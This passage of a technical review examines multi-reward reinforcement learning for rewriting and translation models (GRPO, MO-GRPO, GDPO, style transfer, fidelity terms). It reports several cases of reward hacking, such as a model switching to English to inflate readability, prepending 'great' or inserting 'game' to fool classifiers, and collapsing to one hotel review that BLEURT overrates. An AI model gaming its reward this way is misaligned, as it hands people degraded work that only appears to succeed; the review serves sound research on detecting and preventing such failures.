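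GRPO raised readability scores and lowered BLEURT scores for all three models. Llama first avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese. In one example, it translated a sentence about technology into a simpler English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability, because it contained no difficult Japanese, and 0.57 on BLEURT. The MO-GRPO version was in Japanese and scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 on BLEURT.

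Adding the scores gives 1.56 for the English sentence and 1.09 for the Japanese one. The summed reward therefore favoured English, the wrong language, and any algorithm that maximised it well would also have shifted toward English. BLEURT contributed by scoring the English sentence not far below a real translation.

The failure was more severe in Chinese. Before training, 14.7 per cent of Llama's outputs were not in Chinese. GRPO raised this to 68.7 per cent, while MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6 per cent. The judge preferred the GRPO model to the starting model 33.2 per cent of the time, and preferred the MO-GRPO model to the starting model 71.7 per cent of the time.

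The standard deviation of Llama's readability scores was roughly two to three times that of its BLEURT scores in Japanese, but 11 to 24 times in Chinese, depending on the type of text. These figures measure variation across many source texts, so they are only a rough guide to the spread within a GRPO group.

Larger groups made the exploitation worse. With Sarashina, increasing the group from two samples to six raised GRPO's final readability from 0.77 to 0.87 and lowered its BLEURT score from 0.67 to 0.64. MO-GRPO's scores hardly changed. More samples give GRPO a better estimate of which outputs earn the highest total reward, but this helps little when that total is a poor measure of the rewrite's quality.

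### Simpler fixes and doubtful results

A direct penalty worked almost as well as MO-GRPO. When Ichihara and colleagues gave a very bad readability score to any output a language detector classed as non-Chinese, GRPO's share of such outputs fell to 1.2 per cent, against 0.6 per cent for MO-GRPO. The judge now preferred the GRPO model to the starting model 71.5 per cent of the time, and preferred the MO-GRPO model to the starting model 74.0 per cent of the time. With about 1,000 test sentences, that difference could be due to chance. But a designer can add such a penalty only after identifying the exploit, and a missing clause is harder to detect than output in the wrong language.

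Like MO-GRPO, fixed scaling kept the model from exploiting readability. Ichihara and colleagues estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation on the 2021 data and used those values throughout training. MO-GRPO scored only slightly better. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than recalculating it for each group. However, the fixed values must be measured beforehand and may not suit every kind of text. Llama's Japanese readability, for example, averaged 0.43 for news and 0.74 for social media posts.

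The choice of model also mattered. The judge preferred Sarashina's translations after GRPO to the starting model's 66 per cent of the time, even though their BLEURT score had fallen. Either the gain in readability was worth the loss, or the loss was smaller than BLEURT indicated. In a further test of larger models, GRPO made the translations of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen more readable without lowering their BLEURT score, and it lowered the score of an eight-billion-parameter Llama by only 0.02.

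The judge preferred Qwen's MO-GRPO translations 88.8 per cent of the time, the highest figure in the Japanese experiment, even though readability and BLEURT were almost the same as before training. The judge must have responded to something that neither reward measured. No people rated the translations, so it is unclear whether readers would share this preference.

The correlation formula also doesn't explain all the differences between methods. Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division by the standard deviation, has the same correlations as GRPO, because rescaling every advantage by the same number doesn't change the correlations. But in Japanese it raised Llama's readability only to 0.77, and it improved Sarashina's BLEURT score. A plausible reason is that GRPO divides by a standard deviation below 1, which enlarges the advantages and makes the KL penalty relatively weak. In Chinese,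 where readability scores varied much more, Dr. GRPO did about as badly as GRPO.

Giving two rewards equal influence can also leave a model with little to learn. Ichihara and colleagues trained Qwen to follow instructions using a quality score that tends to favour long answers and a reward for matching a reference's length. GRPO raised the quality score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered the length reward from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO ended at 5.51 and 0.44, hardly different from the starting model. When two normalised rewards oppose each other strongly, they nearly cancel, so most advantages are small. Ichihara and colleagues consider staying close to the starting model the right outcome here, but a designer who wants warmer rewrites may disagree.

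### Pass/fail fidelity terms

When every rewrite in the group passes, a pass/fail fidelity term has the same value for all of them, so it adds nothing to any advantage under either method. This is partly intentional, since Zogaj and colleagues chose a pass/fail term so that near-copies would earn nothing extra.

However, only the proxy steers training in groups where every rewrite passes the fidelity check. If 95 per cent of a policy's rewrites pass, 66 per cent of groups of eight contain no failure. In those groups, the update can move the policy towards the fidelity threshold, and the fidelity term does nothing to counter it. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports a run with a single pass/fail reward and groups of four in which 69 per cent of the logged groups gave no learning signal at all.

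As soon as one rewrite fails, separate normalisation makes the term very strong. If p is the share of the group that passes, the normalised scores, which *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives for any pass/fail reward, are

√((1 − p) / p) for a pass and −√(p / (1 − p)) for a failure.

With one failure in eight, p is 7/8, so the failing rewrite gets an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others gets +0.38. The size of the penalty doesn't affect these values, because the normalisation cancels it.

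With equal weights, a lone failure in a group of eight can't earn a positive advantage, because its normalised fidelity score is −2.65 and its normalised empathy score can be at most 2.65. The protection is much weaker when failure is common. If seven of the eight rewrites fail, each failure's fidelity score is only −0.38. If one of those failures is a generic comforting rewrite with empathy one standard deviation above the group's average, its advantage is +0.62, so the update makes it more likely.

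Rare failures cause a different problem. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) points out that, as the pass rate approaches 1, the remaining failures get larger negative advantages but appear less often, so the corrections become sparse and possibly unstable. In a group of 64, a single failure would get an advantage of −7.9.

*TRiMS* (2026), which trains models to reason more briefly, addresses the opposite problem, rare successes, by dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group. This reduces the largest advantages only if scores vary more across the batch than within the group. If one in 40 rewrites in the batch fails, the batch's standard deviation is only 0.16, and a lone failure in a group of eight would get an advantage of −5.6 instead of −2.65.

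### When small differences become large ones

A graded fidelity score nearly always varies between rewrites, but the variation may not reflect differences in meaning. Suppose eight faithful rewrites have cosine similarities between 0.950 and 0.953. Normalising each reward separately scales up these differences until they count as much as the differences in empathy. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation makes an update noisier as the variance of the rewards shrinks.

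If cosine similarity measures fidelity, the stretching would also strengthen the incentive to copy the source's wording. The published MO-GRPO code adds 0.0001 to each standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but that is too small to prevent the stretching. Adding something like 0.02 would keep differences of a few thousandths small, but it would be another setting to choose.

Ordinary GRPO can enlarge small differences too. If every rewrite in a group gets the same empathy score, all the variation in the total reward comes from the other terms, and dividing by the group's standard deviation scales that variation up to the usual size. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses this effect in agents that earn a small extra reward for predictions. When every attempt in a group fails the main task, normalisation cancels the weight on that extra reward. A small length bonus added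 to a gated reward could have the same effect whenever all the rewrites in a group fail the gate.

### GDPO and later methods

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which appeared a few months after MO-GRPO, also normalises each reward separately, but it starts from the problem that summing rewards loses information. Suppose two samples are scored on two pass/fail rewards. GRPO assigns advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. Separate normalisation gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second, so training reinforces a sample more strongly when it passes both tasks.

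Liu and colleagues also claim that separate normalisation helps when every sample in a group earns exactly one of the two rewards. With equal weights, however, each sample's two normalised scores cancel. If half of the rewrites are faithful but cold and the others are warm but unfaithful, neither GRPO nor separate normalisation pushes the policy toward either kind.

After summing the normalised rewards, GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation) normalises the sum across the whole batch so that advantages don't grow with the number of rewards. Liu and colleagues found that training sometimes failed to converge without this step.

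GDPO was compared with GRPO on models learning to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GDPO averaged 32.8 per cent accuracy and 80.7 per cent correct formatting, against 30.2 and 76.3 per cent for GRPO. When GRPO was run without dividing by the standard deviation, correct formatting fell to 0 per cent. The division probably helped GRPO learn the format by enlarging differences in the format reward within groups where correctness was constant.

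Other researchers have found GDPO less reliable. In *What Broke & Why*, an account of training language models on a small budget, Verma (2026) calls it an idea that failed. In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to solve maths problems within a length limit, weighting accuracy and length equally.

| Training | Accuracy, 4B model | Within limit, 4B model | Accuracy, 8B model | Within limit, 8B model |
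|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.8% | 90.4% | 33.3% | 94.3% |
| Summed rewards | 39.0% | 96.4% | 46.3% | 98.7% |
| Separate normalisation | 38.8% | 96.2% | 45.4% | 98.8% |
| GDPO | 13.4% | 97.8% | 14.7% | 100.0% |
| DVAO | 42.2% | 99.9% | 47.5% | 99.9% |

GDPO kept answers short but left both models less accurate than before training. Separate normalisation without the batch step did about as well as summing, so the batch step is the most likely cause. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows one way this step could do harm. For a single reward, if the reward varies within only a quarter of the groups, the batch step doubles the advantages in those groups. Jiang and colleagues didn't test this explanation. In their tool-calling experiments, GDPO was slightly more accurate than summed rewards, but the larger model used the required format less often (68 per cent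 of cases, against 76 per cent with summed rewards).

DVAO, their alternative, weights each normalised reward by its standard deviation. This cancels the normalisation and restores the differences in the original sum, so only the overall size of the advantages changes. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) also keeps these differences and replaces only the denominator. In the example with four rewrites, generic comfort would still get the highest advantage under both methods, at 0.93 for DVAO and 0.50 for CorrGRPO, compared with 1.24 under GRPO.

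Both methods outperformed GRPO in their own tests, which suggests that update size itself matters. In Hu and colleagues' coding experiments, GDPO and GRPO performed nearly equally for three of the four model sizes. Many of the coding rewards support one another, since a program has to compile before it can pass a test. Those experiments therefore provide little evidence about a proxy that rises as fidelity falls.

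The closest test of that conflict outside translation comes from image generation. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) describes training an image model on faithfulness to the prompt and on PickScore, a learned score for human preference. Training on either reward alone lowered the other. Training on both with GDPO raised both, and it raised faithfulness more than training on faithfulness alone did.

Normalisation doesn't stop a model from favouring an easy reward. In their maths experiments, Liu and colleagues found that reducing the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often a seven-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better, raising GDPO's accuracy on a hard competition set from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent.

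More recent methods change the weights during training. *SAW* (2026) adjusts them by stage, because one reward often stops improving while another is still changing. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* extends GDPO by reducing the influence of rewards that are close to their maximum. That reduction could be risky for a fidelity term, which is often near its maximum before training starts because the starting model keeps most of the meaning. The protection would then be weak until the rewrites had already begun to lose meaning.

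## What style-transfer experiments show

Style transfer means rewriting a text in another style while keeping its content, for example by making an informal message formal. Style-transfer experiments provide the clearest ablations of the fidelity term, because two research groups trained the same models with a style reward alone, a fidelity term alone, and both.

Most style-transfer experiments use one of two tasks. In formality transfer, models rewrite informal sentences from Yahoo Answers as formal ones, or the reverse, and people have written their own versions of the same sentences in the other style. In sentiment transfer, models turn a negative restaurant or product review into a positive one, or the reverse.

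### Rewards for style and reconstruction

Luo and colleagues combined their harmonic-mean reward for style and reconstruction with supervised training. They had no paired examples, so they used two networks, one for each direction of transfer, to produce training pairs for each other. One network rewrote a real review, and the other learned to recover the original from the rewrite.

Three annotators, who didn't know which system had written each text, rated Yelp rewrites from 1 to 5 for style, content and fluency. A rewrite counted as successful if it scored at least 4 on all three.

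| Training | Style | Content | Fluency | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and supervised pairs | 4.11 | 4.33 | 4.31 | 54% |
| Rewards only | 4.29 | 4.08 | 3.73 | 43% |
| Supervised pairs only | 3.45 | 4.19 | 4.31 | 41% |

Adding the style and reconstruction rewards to supervised training greatly improved the style without lowering the content rating. This is good evidence for the composite reward because the ratings came from people. It doesn't show what the reconstruction reward contributed, because Luo and colleagues never trained with the style reward alone.

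The middle row suggests that the term was fairly weak without supervised training, since the content rating fell to 4.08 even though the term was still part of the reward. Both scorers gave high ratings to a rewrite that changed "really slow and lazy service" to "really great and great service".

### Adding and removing a BLEU reward

Sancheti, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforced Rewards Framework for Text Style Transfer*, tested each reward term separately. They first trained an LSTM, an older type of neural network, for 10 passes through the data to reproduce human rewrites. They then continued this supervised training for five more passes, adding a classifier's style score, a BLEU reward or both. The BLEU reward compared the output with the human rewrite, not with the source. For the last two rows of the table, they added the terms one after the other, for five passes each.

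| Added terms | To formal: BLEU | To formal: style | To informal: BLEU | To informal: style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.263 | 77.4% | 0.280 | 50.3% |
| Style | 0.240 | 80.1% | 0.271 | 52.7% |
| BLEU | 0.272 | 74.9% | 0.281 | 48.7% |
| Both together | 0.259 | 77.2% | 0.271 | 52.7% |
| BLEU, then style | 0.227 | 81.7% | 0.259 | 54.4% |
| Style, then BLEU | 0.286 | 72.3% | 0.298 | 51.6% |

For formal rewrites, the style term alone lowered BLEU by 0.023. Adding the BLEU reward recovered most of the loss, but style accuracy fell back, so the model with both terms scored almost the same as the model with neither. For informal rewrites, adding the BLEU reward to the style term changed nothing.

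Training on the terms one after another mostly favoured whichever came last. Sancheti and colleagues chose the system trained on style and then BLEU as their final one because it had the best combined score. It also had 10 more passes of supervised training than the model with no added terms. The extra training could explain some of its higher BLEU score but not all of it, because the system trained in the reverse order had just as much and ended with the lowest BLEU scores.

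Crowd workers compared 50 of the final system's outputs with those of the model trained without the style or fidelity term. For formal rewrites, they rated the final system better on content 70 per cent of the time and better on style 89 per cent. The classifier had scored the other model higher on style. Nobody rated the model trained with the style term alone, so the human ratings don't show how much the fidelity term contributed.

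### The larger ablation in *Thank you BART!*

In *Thank you BART! Rewarding Pre-Trained Models Improves Formality Style Transfer*, Lai, Toral and Nissim (2021) repeated the comparison with two pre-trained language models, GPT-2 and BART, which they fine-tuned on about 52,000 sentence pairs for each of two topics. The style reward was the classifier's probability for the target style minus its probability for the original style. The fidelity term again compared BLEU scores computed against a human rewrite. Supervised training continued throughout.

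They also measured BLEURT, which no reward included. The table shows the results for the 139-million-parameter version of BART with all the training data.

| Reward | Entertainment: style | Entertainment: BLEU | Entertainment: BLEURT | Relationships: style | Relationships: BLEU | Relationships: BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 0.578 | 0.048 | 80.1% | 0.600 | 0.080 |
| Style | 84.1% | 0.571 | 0.045 | 87.4% | 0.601 | 0.067 |
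| BLEU | 77.7% | 0.576 | 0.050 | 79.8% | 0.602 | 0.078 |
| Both | 85.9% | 0.577 | 0.044 | 88.2% | 0.595 | 0.068 |

Across both models, both topics and three amounts of training data, the style reward raised style accuracy in all 12 cases, by an average of 8 percentage points. It also lowered BLEURT in all 12, but only by 0.009 on average. For comparison, BART without rewards scored about 0.04 higher than GPT-2 on the entertainment sentences.

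Adding the BLEU reward to the style reward did not reverse this small loss. Average BLEURT stayed the same, and BLEU itself rose in five cases and fell in seven, with an average change of less than 0.001.

In Lai and colleagues' experiments, the BLEU reward alone raised the BLEU score of a network trained from scratch only from 0.403 to 0.412 on the entertainment sentences, although that network had much more room to improve than the pre-trained models. This doesn't fit their suggestion that the reward had little to add because pre-trained models already preserve content well.

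The reward's small size is a more likely explanation. Lai and colleagues calculated it from the difference in BLEU between a sampled rewrite and the model's *greedy* rewrite, which takes the most likely word at each step. They gave this difference a weight of 0.2, so a gain of 0.10 in BLEU produced a reward of 0.02. The style reward had a weight of 1 and could range from −1 to 1.

The published formula also subtracts the sampled rewrite's BLEU from the greedy rewrite's. This is the wrong order for a reward, which training maximises, though it would be right for a loss, which training minimises. The error may be only in the paper, but if it was also in the code, the BLEU reward would have favoured rewrites with lower BLEU.

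Continued supervised training probably matters as well, because it pushes the model towards human rewrites that keep the content and so acts as a second fidelity term. Neither this ablation nor Sancheti and colleagues' shows what happens when a model trains on a style reward with nothing to preserve the meaning.

No people judged the BART and GPT-2 rewrites, and the automatic metrics sometimes missed changes in meaning. In one published example, the source sentence praises the singer Omarion. BART changed the name to Omar and scored 0.589 on BLEU, while GPT-2 kept the name and scored 0.350. BLEURT also scored the BART rewrite slightly higher. In another example, GPT-2 dropped the advice to avoid hot dogs. Its BLEU score was 0.599, almost the same as the 0.610 for a BART rewrite that kept the advice, although BLEURT did detect the omission.

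### Similarity to the source

In *On Learning Text Style Transfer with Direct Rewards*, Liu, Neubig and Wieting (2020) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 without paired examples, first with a reconstruction objective and then with rewards that included the cosine similarity between embeddings of the source and the rewrite. Every version had some fidelity term, so the experiments compared different terms but didn't test whether one is needed.

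Replacing cosine similarity with BLEU against the source raised word overlap on Yelp from 0.53 to 0.59. Embedding similarity stayed at about 0.82, and style accuracy fell from 94.2 to 91.3 per cent. The model trained with BLEU also produced more rewrites like "great this was my first stop in looking for a wedding dress". Adding "great" at the front often fooled the classifier while leaving the source's word sequences intact.

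The cosine reward allowed the same trick. A version trained without rewards for fluency and naturalness reached 95.2 per cent style accuracy on Yelp, but only 58.4 per cent once Liu and colleagues deleted the first word of every output. When they added the fluency reward and a network trained to distinguish the model's outputs from real sentences, the same deletion lowered accuracy only from 94.2 to 88.2 per cent.

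In the Amazon review data, the word "game" occurred in 7,548 negative training reviews and only 58 positive ones, so the classifier treated it as a sign of negative sentiment. One version of the policy exploited this. When asked to make 500 positive reviews negative, it used "game" 291 times, for example by changing "this one does the job" to "this game does the job". Its style accuracy was 83.2 per cent, against 62.2 per cent for the final model, whose classifier kept learning during training. The change of subject barely affected BLEU against human rewrites, which was 0.290 for the exploiting version and 0.301 for the final model.

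Human raters and the style classifier ranked the systems differently. On Amazon, the classifier put style accuracy at 79.9 per cent for Tag&Gen, an earlier system, and 62.2 per cent for the final model. But raters who scored 100 outputs from each system on a scale from 1 to 3 gave the final model 2.09 for style and Tag&Gen 1.98. They also rated the final model higher for content, at 2.10 to 1.95, although Tag&Gen's outputs had slightly more word overlap with the source. The raters did not see the ablated versions.

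These weaknesses affect the two BLEU ablations differently. Training on BLEU and then measuring BLEU should exaggerate the benefit of a BLEU reward, but Lai and colleagues still found almost no benefit. This makes their negative result fairly convincing for the small weight they used. The gains that Sancheti and colleagues measured are less convincing, because their only content measure for the separate terms is the one they trained on.

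### Recent systems without a fidelity ablation

Language models have improved greatly since these experiments, but the newer work on style provides less evidence about the fidelity term. Gu and colleagues trained a 783-million-parameter Flan-T5 to rewrite texts to match one of four reading levels or one of five star ratings. They began with supervised training on rewrites by GPT-4o-mini, then used PPO. The reward weighted the style of the whole text at 0.5, its vocabulary at 0.3, and consistency with the source, measured by token matching, at 0.2.

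They tested each style reward without the other but always kept the consistency reward, which they describe as outside the study's main focus. In the table, "miss" is the average distance between the target and the result, on the Flesch readability scale or in stars. "Overlap" is ROUGE-L, which measures the words that the source and the rewrite share in the same order.

| Training | Readability: miss | Readability: overlap | Sentiment: miss | Sentiment: overlap |
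|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 8.8 | 60.5 | 0.223 | 45.2 |
| Whole-text style and consistency | 6.4 | 59.0 | 0.218 | 48.2 |
| Vocabulary and consistency | 5.6 | 57.0 | 0.220 | 48.0 |
| All three rewards | 5.9 | 58.3 | 0.224 | 47.8 |

The published sentiment miss for all three rewards is 0.219, but it includes an arithmetic slip for the highest rating, which the table corrects.

The closer a model came to the target readability level, the less its rewrites overlapped with the source. Gu and colleagues point out that making vocabulary harder or easier necessarily reduces overlap, so the drop may not mean that content was lost. Their explanation is reasonable, but it leaves the study without a good measure of meaning. In one published example, the rewrite changes a restaurant's "efficient" staff to "always friendly" and omits that the restaurant is busy.

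For sentiment, PPO barely changed the star ratings but raised the overlap. The supervised model was already close to its targets, so consistency may have been the easiest part of the reward to improve. Only a run without the consistency reward could confirm this.

In *DR GENRÉ*, Li, Nham and colleagues (2025) trained a PaLM 2 model to correct facts, change style and revise emails on request. One reward model rates how well the rewrite follows the instruction, and another rates whether it is internally consistent. A formula also penalises the amount of editing. This penalty is the only part of the reward that directly favours closeness to the source, and it measures changes in wording rather than meaning. The weights on the three scores depend on the task.

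For changes of style, they also measured entailment between the source and the rewrite in both directions, which their reward did not include.

| Training | Follows instruction | Entailment | Reverse entailment | Amount of editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.916 | 0.891 | 0.872 | 0.108 |
| Same weights for every task | 0.943 | 0.917 | 0.859 | 0.120 |
| Task-specific weights | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.868 | 0.154 |

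With task-specific weights, the model followed instructions better and edited more, while entailment hardly changed. This is more encouraging than a stable BLEU score, because entailment was not part of the training and is better suited to catching a reversed statement. On the fact-correction task, where most of the text should stay the same, task-specific weights cut the amount of editing from 0.058 to 0.027. However, every version included the editing penalty, so its separate effect is unknown.

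Gemini 1.5 Ultra, rather than human raters, judged how well the rewrites followed instructions. When it compared revised emails directly, the order of the answers affected its preferences. It favoured the task-specific model over the supervised one by 0.435 to 0.097 when the task-specific model's answer came second, but only by 0.258 to 0.206 when it came first. In one example, it praised the line "Celebrate with me!", which was in neither the original email nor the request, and a judge that rewards such additions is a poor check on fidelity.

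Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, trained eight-billion-parameter models to write stories in the style of Jane Austen, Charles Dickens, Thomas Hardy or Mark Twain. Their reward includes a "content" score with a weight of 0.3, for which a language model rates the story's coherence, characters and readability. The model does not compare the story with a source text, so the score does not measure fidelity. Each prompt supplies a plot, but no part of the reward measures whether the story follows it.

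The style reward, which has a weight of 0.6, compares the story with a passage from the author's book. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that shared words and subject matter may still affect this comparison. The policy could therefore raise its style score by borrowing the book's content. The trained models averaged 0.893 for style, while the best untrained model scored between 0.370 and 0.663 depending on the author. However, the same judge produced both the reward and these results, and the experiments did not remove the content score.

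### When the style is part of the meaning

A fidelity term is easiest to justify when the style can change without changing the facts. Formality usually allows this, since "I want to be on TV!" and "I would like to be on television" make the same statement. Successful sentiment transfer has to change the meaning, because a review that calls the food delicious contradicts one that calls it awful.

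In one of Liu, Neubig and Wieting's examples, a near-copy of the source earned a higher similarity reward than a rewrite that did the task. The source complains that Wendy's is cheap with drink refills. Their final model turned this into praise, as required, writing that Wendy's "has been great with their drink refills", and scored 0.849 for similarity. A rewrite that only added "great" before the original complaint scored 0.975.

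They weight similarity by 20, so that difference is worth about 2.5 points. Their style reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability, weighted by 2. If we ignore the other terms, the real transfer can therefore earn more only when the classifier gives the altered complaint less than about a 28 per cent chance of being positive.

Copying the source is also hard to beat on content measures in sentiment transfer. On Yelp, unchanged reviews had a BLEU score of 0.225 against human rewrites, compared with 0.207 for the final model. On Amazon, the scores were 0.400 for copying and 0.301 for the final model. For formality, the final model scored higher than copying, 0.463 to 0.415.

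A more accurate fidelity scorer would make the conflict worse. A working entailment model should reject every successful change of sentiment, because the original and rewritten reviews contradict each other. Cosine similarity is usable for this task partly because it changes little when meaning is reversed, which also makes it unsafe for medical notices.

A sentiment rewrite should preserve a narrower kind of content, such as which restaurant and dish the review describes. Gu and colleagues accordingly prompted GPT-4o-mini to generate sentiment pairs by keeping the food, service and atmosphere but changing how the review describes them. Even this content can be hard to separate from sentiment. Luo and colleagues give the example of food so overcooked that it had "the consistency of canned tuna fish". The tuna is part of the complaint, not something on the menu, so a positive rewrite has to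 remove it.

Many practical tasks fall between formality transfer and sentiment transfer. *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback* (2024) describes a policy trained with PPO to make arguments more appropriate while preserving as much of their content as possible. An insult might affect only the tone or might be part of the writer's argument, and a similarity score does not distinguish between the two cases.

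### Keeping the meaning but removing the names

Rewriting for privacy makes the conflict explicit. As well as rewarding similarity, Shi and colleagues penalise surviving names, which are often part of the meaning. They describe the general trade-off with this loss, which training should make small:

L = ‖m(x) − m(y)‖ − γ × ‖s(x) − s(y)‖

Here x is the source, y is the rewrite, m is an embedding of meaning, s is an embedding of writing style, and γ is the weight given to disguising the author. The loss falls when the rewrite stays close to the source in meaning and moves away from it in style. To support separating style from meaning, Shi and colleagues show that texts by the same author cluster clearly in their style embeddings but only weakly in ordinary BERT embeddings.

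That separation helps with an author's habits, such as punctuation or sentence length, but not with names, which are part of the content. The prompt therefore lists the personal details found in the source and includes an instruction to obscure or generalise them.

Removing a name lowers a token-matching similarity score only slightly. Suppose a rewrite of 20 tokens replaces a town's name with "town", and the similarity of that token's closest match falls from 1 to 0.7. The average similarity drops by only 0.015, so even a modest penalty on names outweighs the drop. But changing the name of a medicine would lower the score by about the same amount, so the score can't be used to separate the change the designer wants from the one the designer doesn't.

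Some private information comes from context rather than names. Shi and colleagues give the example of a writer who stops at a new taco truck after a day of coding, which suggests that the writer lives in a technology centre such as San Jose. Hiding that clue means removing the truck or the coding, which is most of what the sentence conveys.

A designer could avoid part of this conflict by comparing the rewrite with a copy of the source in which general terms replace the sensitive names. Removing a name would no longer lower the fidelity score, but someone would still have to decide which details are sensitive.

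## How policies exploit the fidelity term itself

A larger weight or a gate would probably have protected the meaning better in the style-transfer experiments that gave the fidelity term a small weight. But neither helps against texts that the fidelity scorer itself overrates, such as the Mandarin chatbot's repeated keywords. Two experiments examine this problem closely. One gave the policy no reward unless its rewrites passed several checks, and the other used a measure of fidelity as the entire reward.

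### A paraphraser that had to pass a gate

Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, trained a paraphrasing model to reword sentences so that a sentiment classifier labelled them differently. They wanted to expose the classifier's mistakes, so a rewrite was useful only if a person would still read the original sentiment in it. This is a demanding test of fidelity checks, because the model can change the label most easily by changing what the sentence expresses.

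Write V for the drop in the classifier's confidence in the original label. The reward was

r = min(10, 35 × V) if V is positive and the rewrite passes every check, and r = 0 otherwise.

The reward therefore reached its maximum once confidence fell by about 29 percentage points. The original checks required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between the source and the rewrite from an embedding model, a contradiction probability below 0.2 from an entailment model, and a probability of at least 0.5 from a grammar model that the sentence was acceptable English.

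These checks weren't enough, so Roth and colleagues adjusted the reward repeatedly during early experiments and added two rules by trial and error. The rewrite had to be within 30 characters of the original's length, and it could not begin or end with a contrast phrase such as "nonetheless" unless the original did.

They illustrate the policy's behaviour with a film review: "safe conduct, however ambitious and well-intentioned, fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye". They report that some behaviours passed the checks and others did not, but they identify only the two they banned. The table's last column is therefore an inference from how the checks work.

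| Behaviour | Change in characters | Check most likely to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the review to "safe conduct." | −82 | Length rule |
| Truncating it after "well-intentioned" | −43 | Length rule |
| Contradicting it by deleting "fails to" | −9 | Contradiction model |
| Adding a second negative, "fails to fail to" | +8 | Contradiction model |
| Adding "although" and "nonetheless" | +22 | Contrast-phrase rule |
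| Padding the end with repeated "and" | +24 | Grammar model |
| Repeating the last phrase | +26 | Grammar model |

The length rule certainly rejects the first two examples, and the phrase rule rejects the added contrast words. Rejecting the other four depends on a model detecting the problem. The length rule also allows a lot of truncation, since 30 characters is almost a third of this review and a larger share of a shorter one.

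In one published success, the source reported that net sales "decreased to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59.9 million", and the rewrite stated that sales "were limited to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59". The rewrite is only 11 characters shorter, but it drops part of the earlier figure and no longer plainly states that sales decreased. The classifier's label changed from negative to neutral, which the new wording partly justifies. The contradiction check is poorly suited to catching this kind of loss, because a text can omit information without contradicting the original.

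Roth and colleagues then tested the gate's decisions on 41 sentences from a financial news dataset. They collected rewrites of these sentences from the trained policy and the untrained paraphraser, keeping those that had passed every check in the gate and changed the classifier's verdict. Three annotators judged by majority vote whether each rewrite kept the original sentiment. Only 59 per cent of the trained policy's rewrites did, compared with all of the untrained paraphraser's.

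The gate looked perfect in this sample before training, but training can change that. Suppose an untrained model writes 900 faithful and 100 unfaithful rewrites, and a gate wrongly accepts five of the unfaithful ones. Fewer than 1 per cent of the accepted rewrites are unfaithful. But those five are likely to change the classifier's label, so they receive high rewards, while the other 95 receive nothing. Training makes rewrites like the five more common, so the share of unfaithful rewrites among the accepted ones rises even though the gate hasn't changed.

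The exact percentages are uncertain. The untrained paraphraser produced successful rewrites for only 18 of the 41 sentences, and those 18 may have been easier to reword faithfully. The annotators were co-authors, although they didn't know which system had written each rewrite. They judged only sentiment, so a rewrite that kept the sentiment but lost a number still counted as a success. The checks used small models to save memory, and Roth and colleagues expect larger ones to do better.

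### Translators trained on a single metric

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, removed the competing reward altogether. They first trained translation models in the ordinary way on human translations, then continued training with one automatic metric as the only objective. For each source sentence x, the model proposed 12 candidate translations, and training reduced the *risk*:

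risk = Σ P(ŷ | x) × Δ(ŷ, y)

Here ŷ is a candidate, y is the human translation, and Δ is a loss that falls as the metric's score rises. Like reinforcement learning, this shifts probability towards candidates with high scores. The table gives the percentage change in each metric for English-to-German translation when the metric used in training was at its highest. A fall of more than 100 per cent means a positive score became negative.

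| Metric used in training | That metric | BLEU | BERTScore | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +4.6 |
| COMET | +13.4 | −14.8 | −3.0 | +13.4 |
| BLEURT | +15.0 | −100.0 | −107.5 | −435.0 |
| BARTScore | +92.2 | −100.0 | −176.8 | −574.4 |

BARTScore measures a text's quality by the probability that a language model assigns to it. Training translation models on BARTScore or BLEURT raised the score but destroyed the translations.

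The model trained on BLEURT translated 689 of the 3,003 test sentences as the same German hotel review, which praises the location and the staff. A version that differed only in one capital letter accounted for another 386, so the two made up 36 per cent of the output. BLEURT scored the review at 0.87 when the reference translation was "123", 0.90 when it was "a", and 0.83 when it was a wish for sunshine. Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal translation, because it earns a high score against any reference. The most frequent German-to-English outputs of the model trained on BARTScore were long repetitions of "Mallorca!".

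Yan and colleagues trace the hotel review to the training data, which contains many similar reviews, so the translation model could produce such sentences easily. BLEURT may overrate such sentences because its training data came partly from the same translation collections, with many synthetic examples added. BARTScore favors repetitive text because a language model can predict it easily and so gives it a high probability. These explanations fit the outputs, but Yan and colleagues present them as suggestions.

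One variant of BARTScore measures the probability of the reference given the translation, so it is closer to the reconstruction reward that Luo and colleagues used for style transfer. Training on this variant produced universal suffixes, which the model could attach to a correct translation without lowering the score. Luo and colleagues' reward could also fail to penalize added text.

The defect in BLEURT depended on the language. Training on BLEURT reduced BLEU by 97 per cent for English-to-Chinese translation, but by only 1 per cent for German-to-English. A designer who had tested BLEURT only on translation into English would probably have considered it safe.

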